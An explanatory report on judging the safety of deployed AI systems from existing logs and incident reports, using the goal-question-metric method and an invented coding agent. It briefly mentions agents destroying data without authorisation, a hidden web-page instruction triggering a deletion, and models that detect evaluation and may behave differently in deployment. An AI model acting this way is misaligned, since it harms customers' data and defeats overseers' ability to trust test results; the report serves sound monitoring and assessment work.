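# Assessing the safety of deployed AI systems from existing logs and incident reports

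## The records a developer holds and what a safety assessment asks of them

A company that runs an AI system keeps many records for reasons other than studying its safety. Engineers keep logs to find bugs, the finance department counts usage for invoices, support staff record complaints, and employees write reports after serious incidents. A safety assessment based on existing records uses them to judge how often the system fails in real use and how much harm the failures do.

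Nobody collected these logs and incident reports to assess safety. In an invented case, a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by running commands on a customer's files, and the agent works through 2,000,000 sessions in a quarter. The developer has logs of those sessions and a file of incident reports. A large customer asks whether the agent is safe. Most log entries don't show whether the session went well or the agent deleted the wrong directory. The incident reports describe failures, but only those that somebody noticed and thought worth writing up. Before it can answer, the developer has to decide what counts as a failure and how many chances the agent had to fail.

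### Failures, incidents and rates

A failure is behaviour that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not it causes harm. An incident is an event in which the system contributed to harm, and a near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure, such as sessions, tool calls, users or miles. A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure in which they could have occurred.

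A hotel's kettles illustrate all five (the numbers are invented). Each kettle must switch itself off when the water boils, and guests boil them 10,000 times in a month. Five times, a kettle fails to switch off, and each of these is a failure. Four of the failures are near misses, because a guest notices and pulls the plug. In the fifth, steam scalds a guest's hand, which is an incident. The exposure is the 10,000 boilings, so the failure rate is one in 2,000 and the incident rate is one in 10,000. If another guest had scalded herself while pouring from a kettle that switched off correctly, the hotel would have a second incident but still only five failures. The hotel's complaints book would probably include the scald and perhaps one of the near misses, but not the number of boilings.

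McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Dividing by passenger miles separates changes in safety from growth in traffic, which a count of deaths would combine. Dividing by flights or flight hours would give different rates.

In aviation, to use McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. Bodies that collect AI incidents disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, includes near misses. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident for the database as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".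 The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that harm has occurred, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare these definitions with several others and find that they differ mainly in how they treat unrealised harm. The laws they examine define narrower terms, such as the EU's "serious incident", but not "incident" itself.

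The difference in definitions affects incident counts. If an engineer stops the coding agent seconds before it wipes a customer's live database, the event is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but not under the OECD's. An analyst who adds up entries from both collections is therefore combining counts based on different definitions.

### What each kind of record holds

Interaction logs are the largest body of material. The software that serves the model writes them automatically, and a typical entry records the time, account number, model version, prompt and output, but not what the user did next. If the agent proposes a faulty function and the customer installs it in a payment system, the log shows only the proposal. A log kept for billing may record only the length of the prompt and output.

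An agent trajectory is a longer log of a single task. It contains the instruction, followed by each tool call (a command, a web request, or a file edit) and its result, in order. For a coding agent this is the most informative record, because it includes, for example, the command that deleted a directory. It usually doesn't show whether that directory held the only copy of someone's work, because the developer mostly does not log the state of the customer's machine. Sidhu and colleagues add that an investigator needs to know about changes to permissions and to the task itself, and they doubt that current agents' memory systems support this tracing well enough.

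Monitoring alerts come from detectors. A detector is any procedure that marks a log entry as a suspected failure, and it can be a rule, a classifier, a language model or a human reviewer. Providers usually use several in layers. In the arrangement that Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more compute-intensive classifiers recheck whatever the filters flagged, and offline monitors periodically review the accumulated logs. An alert typically consists of a time, the name of the detector, perhaps a score, and a pointer to the session. Many alerts turn out to be unfounded, and when they arrive faster than people can check them, unresolved cases accumulate in the records.

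Sessions that trigger no alert are the larger worry. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study uses "incident" to mean a disturbance of a running service, so the figure does not apply to harmful behaviour by a model. Still, an outage is, if anything, easier for an automated monitor to detect than a plausible wrong answer.

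User complaints range from a click on a thumbs-down button to a letter from a lawyer. They are often the only record of the harm a failure caused, since the person complaining knows what the harm was. But people don't complain about failures they never notice. For example, a customer who cannot read code will not report a security hole that an agent left in it. Outsiders, such as people whose data later leak through that hole, usually don't know which company to write to.

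Staff write an internal incident report after someone decides that an event deserves one. A good report gives a timeline, the affected versions, a probable cause and the repair, and it can preserve facts that no log contains, such as who approved a weaker safeguard. The dates can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template doesn't define its field for an incident's end date, so one author may enter the day of the repair and another the day the harm stopped. Near misses are easily left out of these reports. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but according to the same paper, nothing comparable is in wide use for AI.

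Public incident databases gather events from outside the company. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same incident under one number. In McGregor's founding paper, for example, incident 3 is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, with 18 reports. McGregor treats the number of reports as a proxy for public interest, because heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both. By 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, most of them from the popular press, according to McGregor and colleagues. They also proposed filing repeated events with the same cause, the same system and similar harms as "variants" of a known incident, because editors could not process each one separately. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws on news media. Such collections help developers learn what can go wrong. In 2020, a search for "translate" led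 to a case in which a man was arrested because his "good morning" was mistranslated, which the designer of a translation feature might not have imagined. The collections don't record how much the systems are used, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

These records partly fill each other's gaps. Logs show exposure as a count of sessions, but they contain hardly any judgement about what went wrong. Complaints and reports supply that judgement but don't show how many sessions took place. Calculating a rate requires both, so details such as whether the complaint form asks for a session number can matter a lot.

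### How this differs from testing and live monitoring

Pre-deployment testing uses inputs that the tester chose, often with known right answers. A tester can give a model the same dangerous request a thousand times, which is impossible with existing logs. If no customer asked the coding agent to touch a payroll system last quarter, the logs contain nothing about payroll systems. However, test results may not carry over to real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons: a model can respond differently to identical input, real users vary more than any test set, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in deployment.

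Live monitoring runs alongside the system and is meant to catch events in time to act on them. Its designers can still add fields to the log, whereas someone assessing last quarter usually cannot recover a detail that nobody logged. But the later assessor can run a slow, compute-intensive detector over old sessions, or apply a definition of failure that nobody had thought of when the sessions took place. The distinction is loose in practice. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement after deployment, which would include retrospective assessment.

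### What NIST found about monitoring deployed systems

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the broadest recent survey of the obstacles, AI 800-4, in March 2026. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers using the same scheme.

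The sessions provide evidence of what practitioners find hard, but they do not measure how common each difficulty is. How often a complaint came up partly reflects who attended. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The literature review stops at June 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then.

Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
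- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure;
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output of high quality;
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse;
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws and directives;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

None of the six is called "safety". A coding agent that deletes the wrong directory has a functionality problem. If a hidden instruction in a web page prompted the deletion, it is a security problem, and if a user approved the command without understanding it, human factors are also involved. A safety assessment therefore draws on records that different teams keep for different reasons.

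When a system runs across many machines and services, the traces of one task are scattered and hard to assemble. Privacy also limits how logs can be used. They can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers can block sharing too. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user. For much real use, no one has established what the correct output would have been, and Rao and colleagues cite work describing labels of correct outputs as often late, costly or unavailable. Logs are also limited evidence of intent. For example, Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations with its Claude models, cannot definitively establish what a user meant to do with a request.

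Incident data have other problems. Each public database applies its own criteria, and workshop participants noted that the collections depend heavily on news coverage. Organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. User feedback is skewed too. One participant expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy, which would make complaints a reasonable place to look for failures but a poor basis for estimating how often they occur.

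Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. Analysts who start from existing records are especially prone to it. Error codes and response times are abundant and tidy, so an analyst can fill a long document with them without addressing whether the agent did damage.

### The European duty to monitor after deployment

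EU law requires some developers to do this kind of work. Under *Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort must be proportionate to the risks. A general coding agent would probably not count as high-risk unless someone built it into a product or use that the Act lists.

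The starting date of the duty in Article 72 is unclear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the legislation in Annex I. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for one group of Annex I products. But a provider can hardly check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect come under the Act only if their design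 changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 72 does not specify which records are relevant, how to analyze them, or what failure rate or statistical standard to apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. Until then, a provider has to decide which questions to answer with its data and what would count as an answer.

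## How the goal-question-metric method works

The goal-question-metric method (GQM) is a way to decide what to measure and why. Its users write down a goal, break it into questions, and choose metrics (numbers or ratings) that would answer each question. Software engineers devised it because organisations often collected data about their projects without knowing what they wanted to learn. An AI developer with three months of logs has much the same problem.

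### Origins at NASA

The method grew out of the Software Engineering Laboratory, which monitored software development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from 1976 (Zelkowitz, *Data Collection and Evaluation for Experimental Computer Science Research*). At the time, many people were promoting techniques for preventing software errors, but few were checking whether the techniques worked. *A Methodology for Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data* (Basili and Weiss, 1982; published in a journal in 1984) proposed a way to check on real projects. Programmers filled in a short form for every change to the software, and the researchers interviewed them when a form looked wrong or incomplete. Basili and Weiss tried this on five projects in two working environments.

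Basili and Weiss's procedure has six steps: set goals, turn them into questions, define categories for the data, design and test a form, collect and check the data, and analyse them. They also describe what goes wrong when someone skips a step. In an earlier study that set out to characterise errors, the researchers began the analysis and then wanted to know what fraction of the errors came from changes made for reasons other than correcting an error. None of the study's goals had concerned such changes, so the researchers had no data to answer the question.

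An assessment based on existing logs always starts this way, because the logging is over before anyone sets the goal. Checking the data is harder too. Basili and Weiss found that up to half of the data could be wrong if nobody validated them, and they interviewed programmers soon after each change because people forget. A customer's account of a directory lost three months ago also depends on memory, although a timestamp that software wrote to a log does not.

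Basili and Weiss let researchers discard a goal if no adequate measure for it exists, which is reasonable in a study of programming techniques. A safety team can't leave a danger out of its assessment just because the logs don't cover it, so it has to report its question about that danger as unanswered.

### Goals, questions and metrics

*The Goal Question Metric Approach* (Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, 1994), the standard account of the method, divides a measurement plan into three levels. The conceptual level holds the goal, the operational level holds questions that describe how to judge whether the goal has been met, and the quantitative level holds the metrics. Metrics can be objective, such as the number of versions of a document, or subjective, such as how readable a text is. Only subjective metrics depend on the viewpoint of the person measuring.

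A goal has four parts. The purpose is what the measurer wants to do, such as evaluate or improve something. The issue is the quality that matters, such as speed or reliability. The object is the product, process or resource to measure. The viewpoint is the person or group that needs the answer. Basili and colleagues add that every goal is relative to a particular environment. Later teaching material, such as the lecture slides *GQM* (2013), lists this context as a separate part of the template.

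Their worked example concerns change requests, the requests that users of a program send in when they want something altered. The goal is to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of change-request processing (object) from the project manager's viewpoint. Six questions and eight metrics follow from it:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| How fast does the team process requests now? | Average cycle time; standard deviation; percentage of cases over an upper limit |
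| Does the team actually follow the documented process? | Project manager's rating; percentage of exceptions that reviews find |
| How far does the actual time differ from the estimate? | Percentage gap between actual and estimated average; manager's evaluation |
| Is performance improving? | Current average as a percentage of the baseline average |
| Is performance satisfactory to the manager? | Manager's evaluation |
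| Is performance visibly improving? | Current average as a percentage of the baseline average |

If the baseline average was ten days and the current average is eight, the metric for improvement is 80, and lower is better. The average can fall while a few requests wait for months, so the speed question also has a metric for cases over the limit. Two of the metrics are each used for two questions. This saves effort, but the data cannot distinguish "improving" from "visibly improving", which are separate questions.

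Some questions describe the object as a whole, some describe the attributes relevant to the issue, and some evaluate those attributes from the chosen viewpoint. These three groups can serve as a rough checklist. For example, a plan with only descriptive questions will produce numbers but no way to judge whether they are good enough.

Basili and colleagues write that measurement must be top-down and that a bottom-up approach "will not work", because software has so many observable features that without a goal nobody knows which to choose or how to interpret them. They also advise using existing data as much as possible, provided the data are available and reliable. This is consistent with a top-down approach if assessors derive their questions from the goal and consider existing records only when choosing metrics. An assessor who starts by listing the fields in the log reverses this order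 and risks the streetlight effect.

### Indicators and organisational aims

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a later version of the method, GQ(I)M, which places an indicator between the question and the metric. An indicator is a chart or table for the final reader, and the team sketches it before working with any data. For example, a team might sketch a line chart of an agent's unauthorised deletions per week, with a mark where a new version of the agent was deployed. This chart requires dates, version numbers, a count of sessions and a judgement on each suspected deletion. If the log has no version numbers, the team finds out before it spends a month classifying sessions.

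GQM+Strategies, which Basili and colleagues developed in the 2000s, extends the method by linking each measurement goal to an organisational aim and to the strategy for reaching it. It also records the assumptions behind each link. For instance, a company's aim may be to sell its coding agent to banks, and its strategy may be to show that the agent does not damage customers' data. This strategy assumes that banks worry mainly about accidental damage. If they care mostly about leaks, the deletion metrics may still be accurate, but they no longer serve the aim.

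### Starting from data that already exist

Most descriptions of GQM assume that a team will collect new data. Mendonça and Basili, in *Validation of an Approach for Improving Existing Measurement Frameworks* (2000), start with an organisation that has collected data for years. They observe that such organisations often collect the same data twice, collect data nobody uses, or hold data that would help colleagues who don't know it exists. Their method combines top-down GQM with bottom-up data mining, and they tested it on the customer satisfaction surveys at IBM's Toronto laboratory.

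The researchers first listed the metrics and the attributes each was meant to capture, found out where the data were and how to access them, and asked the data manager who used the data and for what. Identifying the metrics was easy because most were survey questions whose wording showed what they were about. Log fields are harder to interpret. A field named "status" may mean that the agent finished its task or only that the server returned an answer, and sometimes the only engineer who knew which has left.

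For the top-down part, the researchers interviewed representatives of three groups that used the data. With the service support group, which helped customers with database problems, they wrote three goals in the GQM template, listed the attributes that mattered for each goal, and matched the attributes to existing survey questions. Eight attributes had no matching question, and four questions covered attributes that the group considered irrelevant. Listing the unmatched attributes is the step that applies most directly to safety work, because it shows, before anyone calculates a rate, which parts of a goal the existing records don't cover.

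The bottom-up part used attribute focusing, a data-mining technique that looks for combinations of answers that occur more or less often than chance would suggest. For two answers A and B, the score is

|P(A) × P(B) − P(A and B)|,

where P is the share of records with that answer. The product P(A) × P(B) is how often the two would coincide if they were unrelated. The software ranks pairs of attributes by their highest score and draws a bar chart for each, and people who know the business then decide whether a chart means anything. In one such chart, customers who had taken part in the decision to buy a product were more satisfied with it than those who had not. Mendonça and Basili suggest that if the product was expensive, the buyers might have been defending their own decision.

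This score ranks rare failures too low, which is a weakness for safety work. In a made-up log, 10% of sessions involve a database, a detector flags 2% of all sessions, and 1% of sessions are both. By chance, only 0.2% would be both, so the score is 0.8 percentage points. If another failure happens once in 100,000 sessions, always during database work, neither term in the formula can exceed one in 100,000. The score is therefore tiny, and the pair ranks at the bottom even though the association is perfect. Dividing the observed share by the expected share would correct the order, giving 5 for the flagged sessions and 10 for the rare failure. But ratios based on one or two events vary widely, so an analyst who uses them will have more chance associations to discard.

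At IBM, the mining produced 74 results. Mendonça and Basili counted 61 as insights about the business and eight as insights about the measurement, and five needed further analysis. One surprising result was that customers who were unhappy with a product's reliability tended to be unhappy on one of the outcomes senior managers cared about most, but high satisfaction with reliability went with relatively little satisfaction on the same outcome. Staff had assumed that the various kinds of satisfaction related to those outcomes in roughly the same way, and some of their existing analyses depended on that assumption.

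The interviews changed the survey more than the mining did. The service support group's interview led to proposals for eight new questions, four of which IBM added in 1997. The documentation group asked for four new questions and suggested dropping two. People who use data usually ask for more and rarely mention what they no longer need. The user interface design group proposed eight new questions.

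The exercise took about 170 person-hours: 45 for the inventory, 60 for the interviews and 65 for the mining. This was a modest addition to the 500 to 800 person-hours a year that improving and using the survey data already took the laboratory, though the 170 hours exclude the time the researchers spent preparing the study. IBM's data manager gave the interviews and the mining the top score for value, and the inventory a middling one.

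The evidence that the method worked is thin, because the researchers were testing their own method at a single site and only the data manager filled in the evaluation questionnaire. By his ratings, the method helped significantly with eight of ten objectives. The two exceptions were assessing how well the individual survey questions were built and whether the way of collecting the data was appropriate. A safety team that copies the method can therefore expect help finding out what it doesn't measure, but less help finding out that an existing metric is bad.

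### The coding agent

The developer of the invented coding agent can now state its goal in GQM terms. All figures are also invented. The purpose is to evaluate, the object is the agent as customers used it last quarter, and the issue is how often it destroys data without authorisation. The viewpoint is the safety team's, and the context is a quarter with 2,000,000 sessions and one version change. The team can read the logs of 1,600,000 sessions, but the developer did not keep logs for the other 400,000.

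The team derives five questions:

| Question | Metric | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent destroy data without authorisation? | Confirmed events divided by readable sessions | Agent trajectories, with a detector and human review |
| How severe are the events? | Share of events with full, partial or no recovery of the data | Complaints, support records, incident reports |
| Did things get better or worse after the version change? | Event rate under the new version compared with the old | Version numbers and times in the logs |
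| How much does the rate differ across tasks? | Event rate for each type of task | The user's instruction at the start of each trajectory |
| How much is unseen? | Share of sessions without readable logs; share of true events that the detector misses | Session counts, retention records, human review of unflagged sessions |

The team can already answer part of the last question, because 20% of the sessions have no readable logs. The detector's misses are a separate problem, because those sessions are in the logs but the team doesn't recognise the event.

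The question about what is unseen concerns the measurement more than the agent. Basili and colleagues allow for it, since they want metrics to help judge the reliability of the measurement model as well as the object being measured. It is probably the most important of the five questions for existing logs. If the 400,000 missing sessions came mostly from customers with strict privacy terms, who may also have the most valuable databases, a low rate in the readable sessions would be weak evidence of a low rate in the missing ones.

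Changing any part of the goal changes the questions. If the purpose were to improve the agent, the team would need to ask about causes, such as whether the agent had misread a path or ignored a refusal. If the viewpoint were a customer's, the rate for that customer's tasks would matter more than the average over all sessions. If it were a finance department's, the team would need to ask what each event cost, which none of the five questions covers.

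The 1994 checklist shows that the team left out two questions. The first is whether the safeguards operated as documented, for instance whether the agent asked for approval before running a deletion command. The second is whether the rate is acceptable. The team could add the first question if the trajectories include approval prompts. It cannot answer the second from logs, because the answer depends on a decision about how much risk the company and its customers will bear.

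### Objections to the method

GQM has no procedure for proving that the questions are complete. Basili and colleagues ask for questions that define the goal "as completely as possible", which leaves completeness to judgement. In the IBM study, the researchers followed the steps when they interviewed the Toronto support group, but the person they interviewed didn't think of service over the internet, so the interview produced no questions about it. A support group at another laboratory later asked for three.

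The team can reduce the risk of missing a question by interviewing people with different viewpoints, comparing its list with the three groups of questions, and using data mining or incident reports to find topics that no one raised. Basili and Weiss also treat the steps as a loop, in which the analysis may produce new questions. None of this shows that the list is complete. The goal is a greater limitation than the list of questions. The customer asked whether the coding agent is safe, but the safety team's goal covers only the destruction of data. An agent that never deleted a file but copied passwords into public code would do well on all five questions. The developer should therefore present the result as an answer about data destruction and set further goals for the other dangers.

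A related complaint is that the method produces too many metrics. Each goal leads to several questions, and each question to several metrics. At IBM, three interviews led to proposals for 20 new survey questions. Collecting too many metrics costs money and takes up attention. It also leads to false discoveries. If a team compares 100 task types between two versions and nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will still flag about five of them.

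Shojaeshafiei, Etzkorn and Anderson (2020), in *Multiple Layers of Fuzzy Logic to Quantify Vulnerabilities in IoT*, reply that the number of metrics grows more slowly than the number of goals or questions, though they offer no data. The change-request example supports them a little, because its six questions use metrics ten times but need only eight different ones. In the coding agent's plan, one set of confirmed events is used to answer the questions about frequency, versions and tasks. The team can also remove a metric that answers no question, but Mendonça and Basili caution that a metric useless to one group may be essential to another, so the team has to ask every group first. With old logs, the number of usable fields limits the metrics anyway, and the larger risk is breaking down the same few fields in too many ways.

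I think the most serious objection a safety team could raise is that a metric may not measure what its name suggests. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, argue that software engineering pays too little attention to construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the attribute it is supposed to. They imagine a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the lectern. Anyone can apply this rule consistently, but the grade has no systematic connection with how well the student did. GQM would not automatically catch such a rule, because a team could write the question "How well is the student doing?", attach the metric "distance from the lectern", and have a complete chart.

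Their main example is mean time to failure, which a standard from the engineering association IEEE offered as a direct measure of reliability. Kaner and Bond question each word in the term. The mean can combine two groups of users and describe neither, such as professional secretaries for whom a word processor rarely fails and occasional typists for whom it fails often. Time can be calendar time or hours of use, and a failure every two weeks is terrible for someone who uses the program ten minutes a day but tolerable for someone who runs it around the clock. It is also unclear what counts as a failure. In a word processor from 1981, the command DS deleted the entire screen, and there was no undo. Users who had been scrolling sentence by sentence sometimes typed it to delete a sentence, and lost hours of work. The manual described the command, so the program was working as its designers intended.

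The coding agent's metric has the same weak points. A session may be a two-minute correction or a night of unattended work, so "events per session" gives equal weight to sessions with very different opportunities for an event. Rates may also differ between experienced engineers and beginners. And if a user tells the agent to clear out old files and it deletes a folder the user had forgotten was important, it is unclear whether the deletion was authorised. The word "authorisation" in the goal needs a clear definition before counting begins, because two teams with different definitions would get different rates from identical logs.

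Despite their criticism, Kaner and Bond propose a remedy close to GQM. They prefer to start with a question, then consider what information could answer it, and define the measure last. They also list ten checks for any proposed metric, beginning with its purpose, and want more validation when the stakes are higher. Briand, Morasca and Basili build validation into a version of the method called GQM/MEDEA. It requires a measure to have the mathematical properties expected of the attribute it measures, and tests the measure against hypotheses stated in advance.

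For the coding agent, a severity score should at least never be lower when the agent destroys the same files plus one more. The team could also predict that higher scores go with more requests to restore backups, and then check. If requests don't rise with the scores, something is wrong with the score or with the records of requests. The basic goal-question-metric chart doesn't require this test, so the team has to decide to run it.

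### Related uses and NIST's draft framework

Two lines of published work come close to this use of GQM. In one, Shojaeshafiei and colleagues applied GQM to network security in a Department of Transportation. They derived questions from security requirements, mapped the questions to published standards, and had the department's experts answer them. Many of the questions are about policy, such as whether the organisation requires two-factor authentication for remote access. The answers show which protections the experts believe are in place, and a log of actual break-ins could contradict them.

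In *Learning from Past Mistakes*, Goruslu (2026) studied resolved defects at a large company that builds web-based software for government, finance and healthcare. The company had used its growing file of them almost entirely to close individual cases. Goruslu used generative AI, with people checking the output, to classify each defect by the kind of failure and the human error behind it, and fed the findings back to engineers. Practitioners judged the classifications accurate. Defect density fell afterwards, but Goruslu treats the link as tentative because there was no comparison group. The study shows that old records can serve a purpose they weren't written for. However, most coding-agent sessions lack the description and repair that come with a closed defect. Neither study covers AI incident reports or the logs of a deployed AI system, so neither is evidence that GQM works on them.

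In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for planning AI evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build an assessment from Events and Tools, which produce data on the areas it wants to measure, called Blocks. The public comment period ended on 6 October 2026, so the details may still change.

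*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the draft framework's four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. Like GQM, the framework starts from the organisation's objectives, chooses measurements afterwards, and has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It gives more prominence than GQM to interpreting the results, which is a separate stage. Basili and colleagues do call for rules of interpretation, but their example stops at the metrics and gives no threshold for a satisfactory cycle time.

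For someone with only old records, the larger difference is in the middle stages. Under TEVV-Athlon, an organisation runs tests that produce the data it needs. The safety team can't collect new data from last quarter, so it has to work out which of its questions it can answer from the surviving data. It could still use the framework for a follow-up, for example by testing the new version on the task types that are scarce in the logs.

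According to Marks, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people start aiming for it. Old logs have an advantage because nobody could have tuned last quarter's agent to a deletion metric that the safety team invented this quarter. The advantage disappears once the metric becomes a target. If managers reward fewer confirmed deletions, engineers can reduce the count by making the agent more careful or the detector less sensitive.

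## Which safety questions existing records can answer

A team can calculate a metric from almost any log, but the metric may not answer the team's question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when people compare systems using data that a company gathered for monitoring or for a regulator. Its main example is self-driving cars, which have years of public failure records. The paper sorts these errors by the type of mismatch between what the data measure and what people use them to claim. An assessor can turn these mismatches into a short test for any question about an AI system's safety.

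### Four mismatches between records and claims

A construct mismatch, a problem Kaner and Bond raise about metrics, occurs when the recorded event does not measure the quality in the claim. Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, which occurred when a car left autonomous mode. Fewer disengagements might mean that the car was safer or that the company told its test drivers to wait longer before taking over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which collects the reports, describes them as records of each company's own testing, not as a comparison between companies. A coding agent's approval prompts are similarly ambiguous. An agent that often asks permission may be careful, or it may keep attempting things it shouldn't.

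An exposure mismatch occurs when someone interprets a count of events without accounting for exposure. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but the crash counts are not adjusted for how far each company's cars drove. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements from four companies and found that adjusting the counts for mileage changed the companies' ranking.

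A domain mismatch occurs when the records come from one set of conditions and the claim covers others. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared 7.14 million miles of driving by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Because the study includes mileage, it is stronger evidence than a list of crashes. Its result still holds only for the kinds of places, roads and conditions in which the cars drove, so a claim about driving in snow would need records of driving in snow.

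A capture mismatch arises from how events get into the records. NHTSA warns that companies differ in how much they can find out about crashes. A company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes, and so look more dangerous, than one that relies on people to call in. Some failures are hard for anyone to capture. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most serious failures of AI systems look like ordinary work, build up over many sessions, or arise between components rather than in a single bad answer. For example, an engineer who has accepted fifty good edits from a coding agent may stop reading them, and the logs don't record when that happens. They do not estimate how common such failures are.

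### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that assessors write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret operational data, setting out first the claim and then the conditions under which the data would support it. The contract has one requirement for each of the four mismatches and a fifth for governance, which covers who can see the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are. Governance matters because the company that runs a system usually has the most complete records and also has an interest in the result. Excluding the company would make many assessments impossible, so they want it to disclose its definitions, methods and limitations instead, and they favour outside audits and replication.

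A contract for the invented coding agent might look like this:

- Claim: the new version destroys customers' data without authorisation less often than the old one.
- Event: the agent deletes or overwrites a file that the user neither asked nor allowed it to change.
- Exposure: sessions in which the agent could write to the customer's files.
- Conditions: last quarter's sessions, except those whose logs the developer did not keep.
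- Capture: the detector and the reviewers who identify events, and the kinds of event they could miss.
- Governance: the team compares the two versions on the same types of task, and an outside auditor can check its decisions.

Nobody has yet shown that such contracts improve assessments. Lin and colleagues' position paper reports no failure rates of its own, and they say further work must establish how well the idea transfers from driving to other systems. Their advice to plan for evaluation before deployment cannot help with logs already collected. Someone who has already seen the data can also word the event or choose the exposure so that the result looks good. The team can limit this risk by fixing the contract before counting anything and keeping a dated copy.

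### A test with five parts

For everyday use, the contract reduces to five checks on a question:

1. Event: does the event have a definition clear enough that two people reading the same log would agree, and does it measure what the claim is about?
2. Capture: if the event happened, would the records contain it?
3. Exposure: does the assessor know how many opportunities there were?
4. Conditions: do the records cover the users, tasks and versions in the claim?
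5. Comparison: if the claim compares two things, did both face similar tasks, and did someone count their failures in the same way?

The first four checks correspond to the four mismatches. The fifth comes from the contract's requirement to specify the comparison, and it applies only to questions that involve one. Lin and colleagues wrote about comparative claims, so applying the first four checks to a single system's failure rate slightly extends their argument.

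A question that fails one check can often still get a weaker answer. If the definition is vague, the team can write a better one and reread the logs. If the exposure is unknown, the team can still report a minimum number of events. If the records cover only some conditions, the team can narrow the claim to those. A failed capture check is harder to repair, because the records don't show how many events are missing.

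The table shows how the test applies to fourteen questions about the coding agent, assuming that the surviving logs contain full trajectories, version numbers, times, approval prompts and the actions that safeguards blocked.

| Question | Check most in doubt | What the records support |
|---|---|---|
| *Usually answerable* | | |
| How often did the agent run a deletion command without the required approval? | None, if the definition is clear | A rate per session |
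| How long did failures go undetected? | Capture: failures that nobody found have no detection date | The delay for failures that somebody found |
| How long did containment take? | Event: "contained" needs a definition | The time from detection to the end of the damage |
| Did a failure recur after a fix? | Exposure: the same kind of task must have come up again | Rates before and after the fix |
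| What share of unsafe actions did safeguards block? | Capture: some unsafe actions go unrecognised | A share of the unsafe actions that the team identified |
| *Answerable with added data or assumptions* | | |
| How much harm did the agent do per user? | Capture: logs show actions but rarely losses | An estimate, if the team can link sessions to users and ask them about losses |
| Is the new version safer than the old one? | Comparison: the two may have had different users and tasks | An estimate, after matching the tasks |
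| Is the agent safer than a competitor's? | Comparison: the companies may define and detect failures differently | An estimate, if the competitor shares records and both use the same definitions |
| How much harm did the agent do in total? | Capture and conditions | A range, with assumptions about missing logs and unreported harm |
| Is the agent safe for a new kind of customer? | Conditions | A forecast, if the new customers resemble existing ones |
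| What caused a failure? | Comparison: the log shows only what did happen | A hypothesis, which reruns with one detail changed can test |
| *Not answerable from the records* | | |
| How likely is a catastrophe unlike anything so far? | Event, exposure and conditions | At most, weak support for a judgement that rests on other evidence |
| How much harm happened outside the logs? | Capture | A list of the harms that the logs could not show |
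| What would have happened without the agent? | Comparison | Nothing, because the agent took part in every session |

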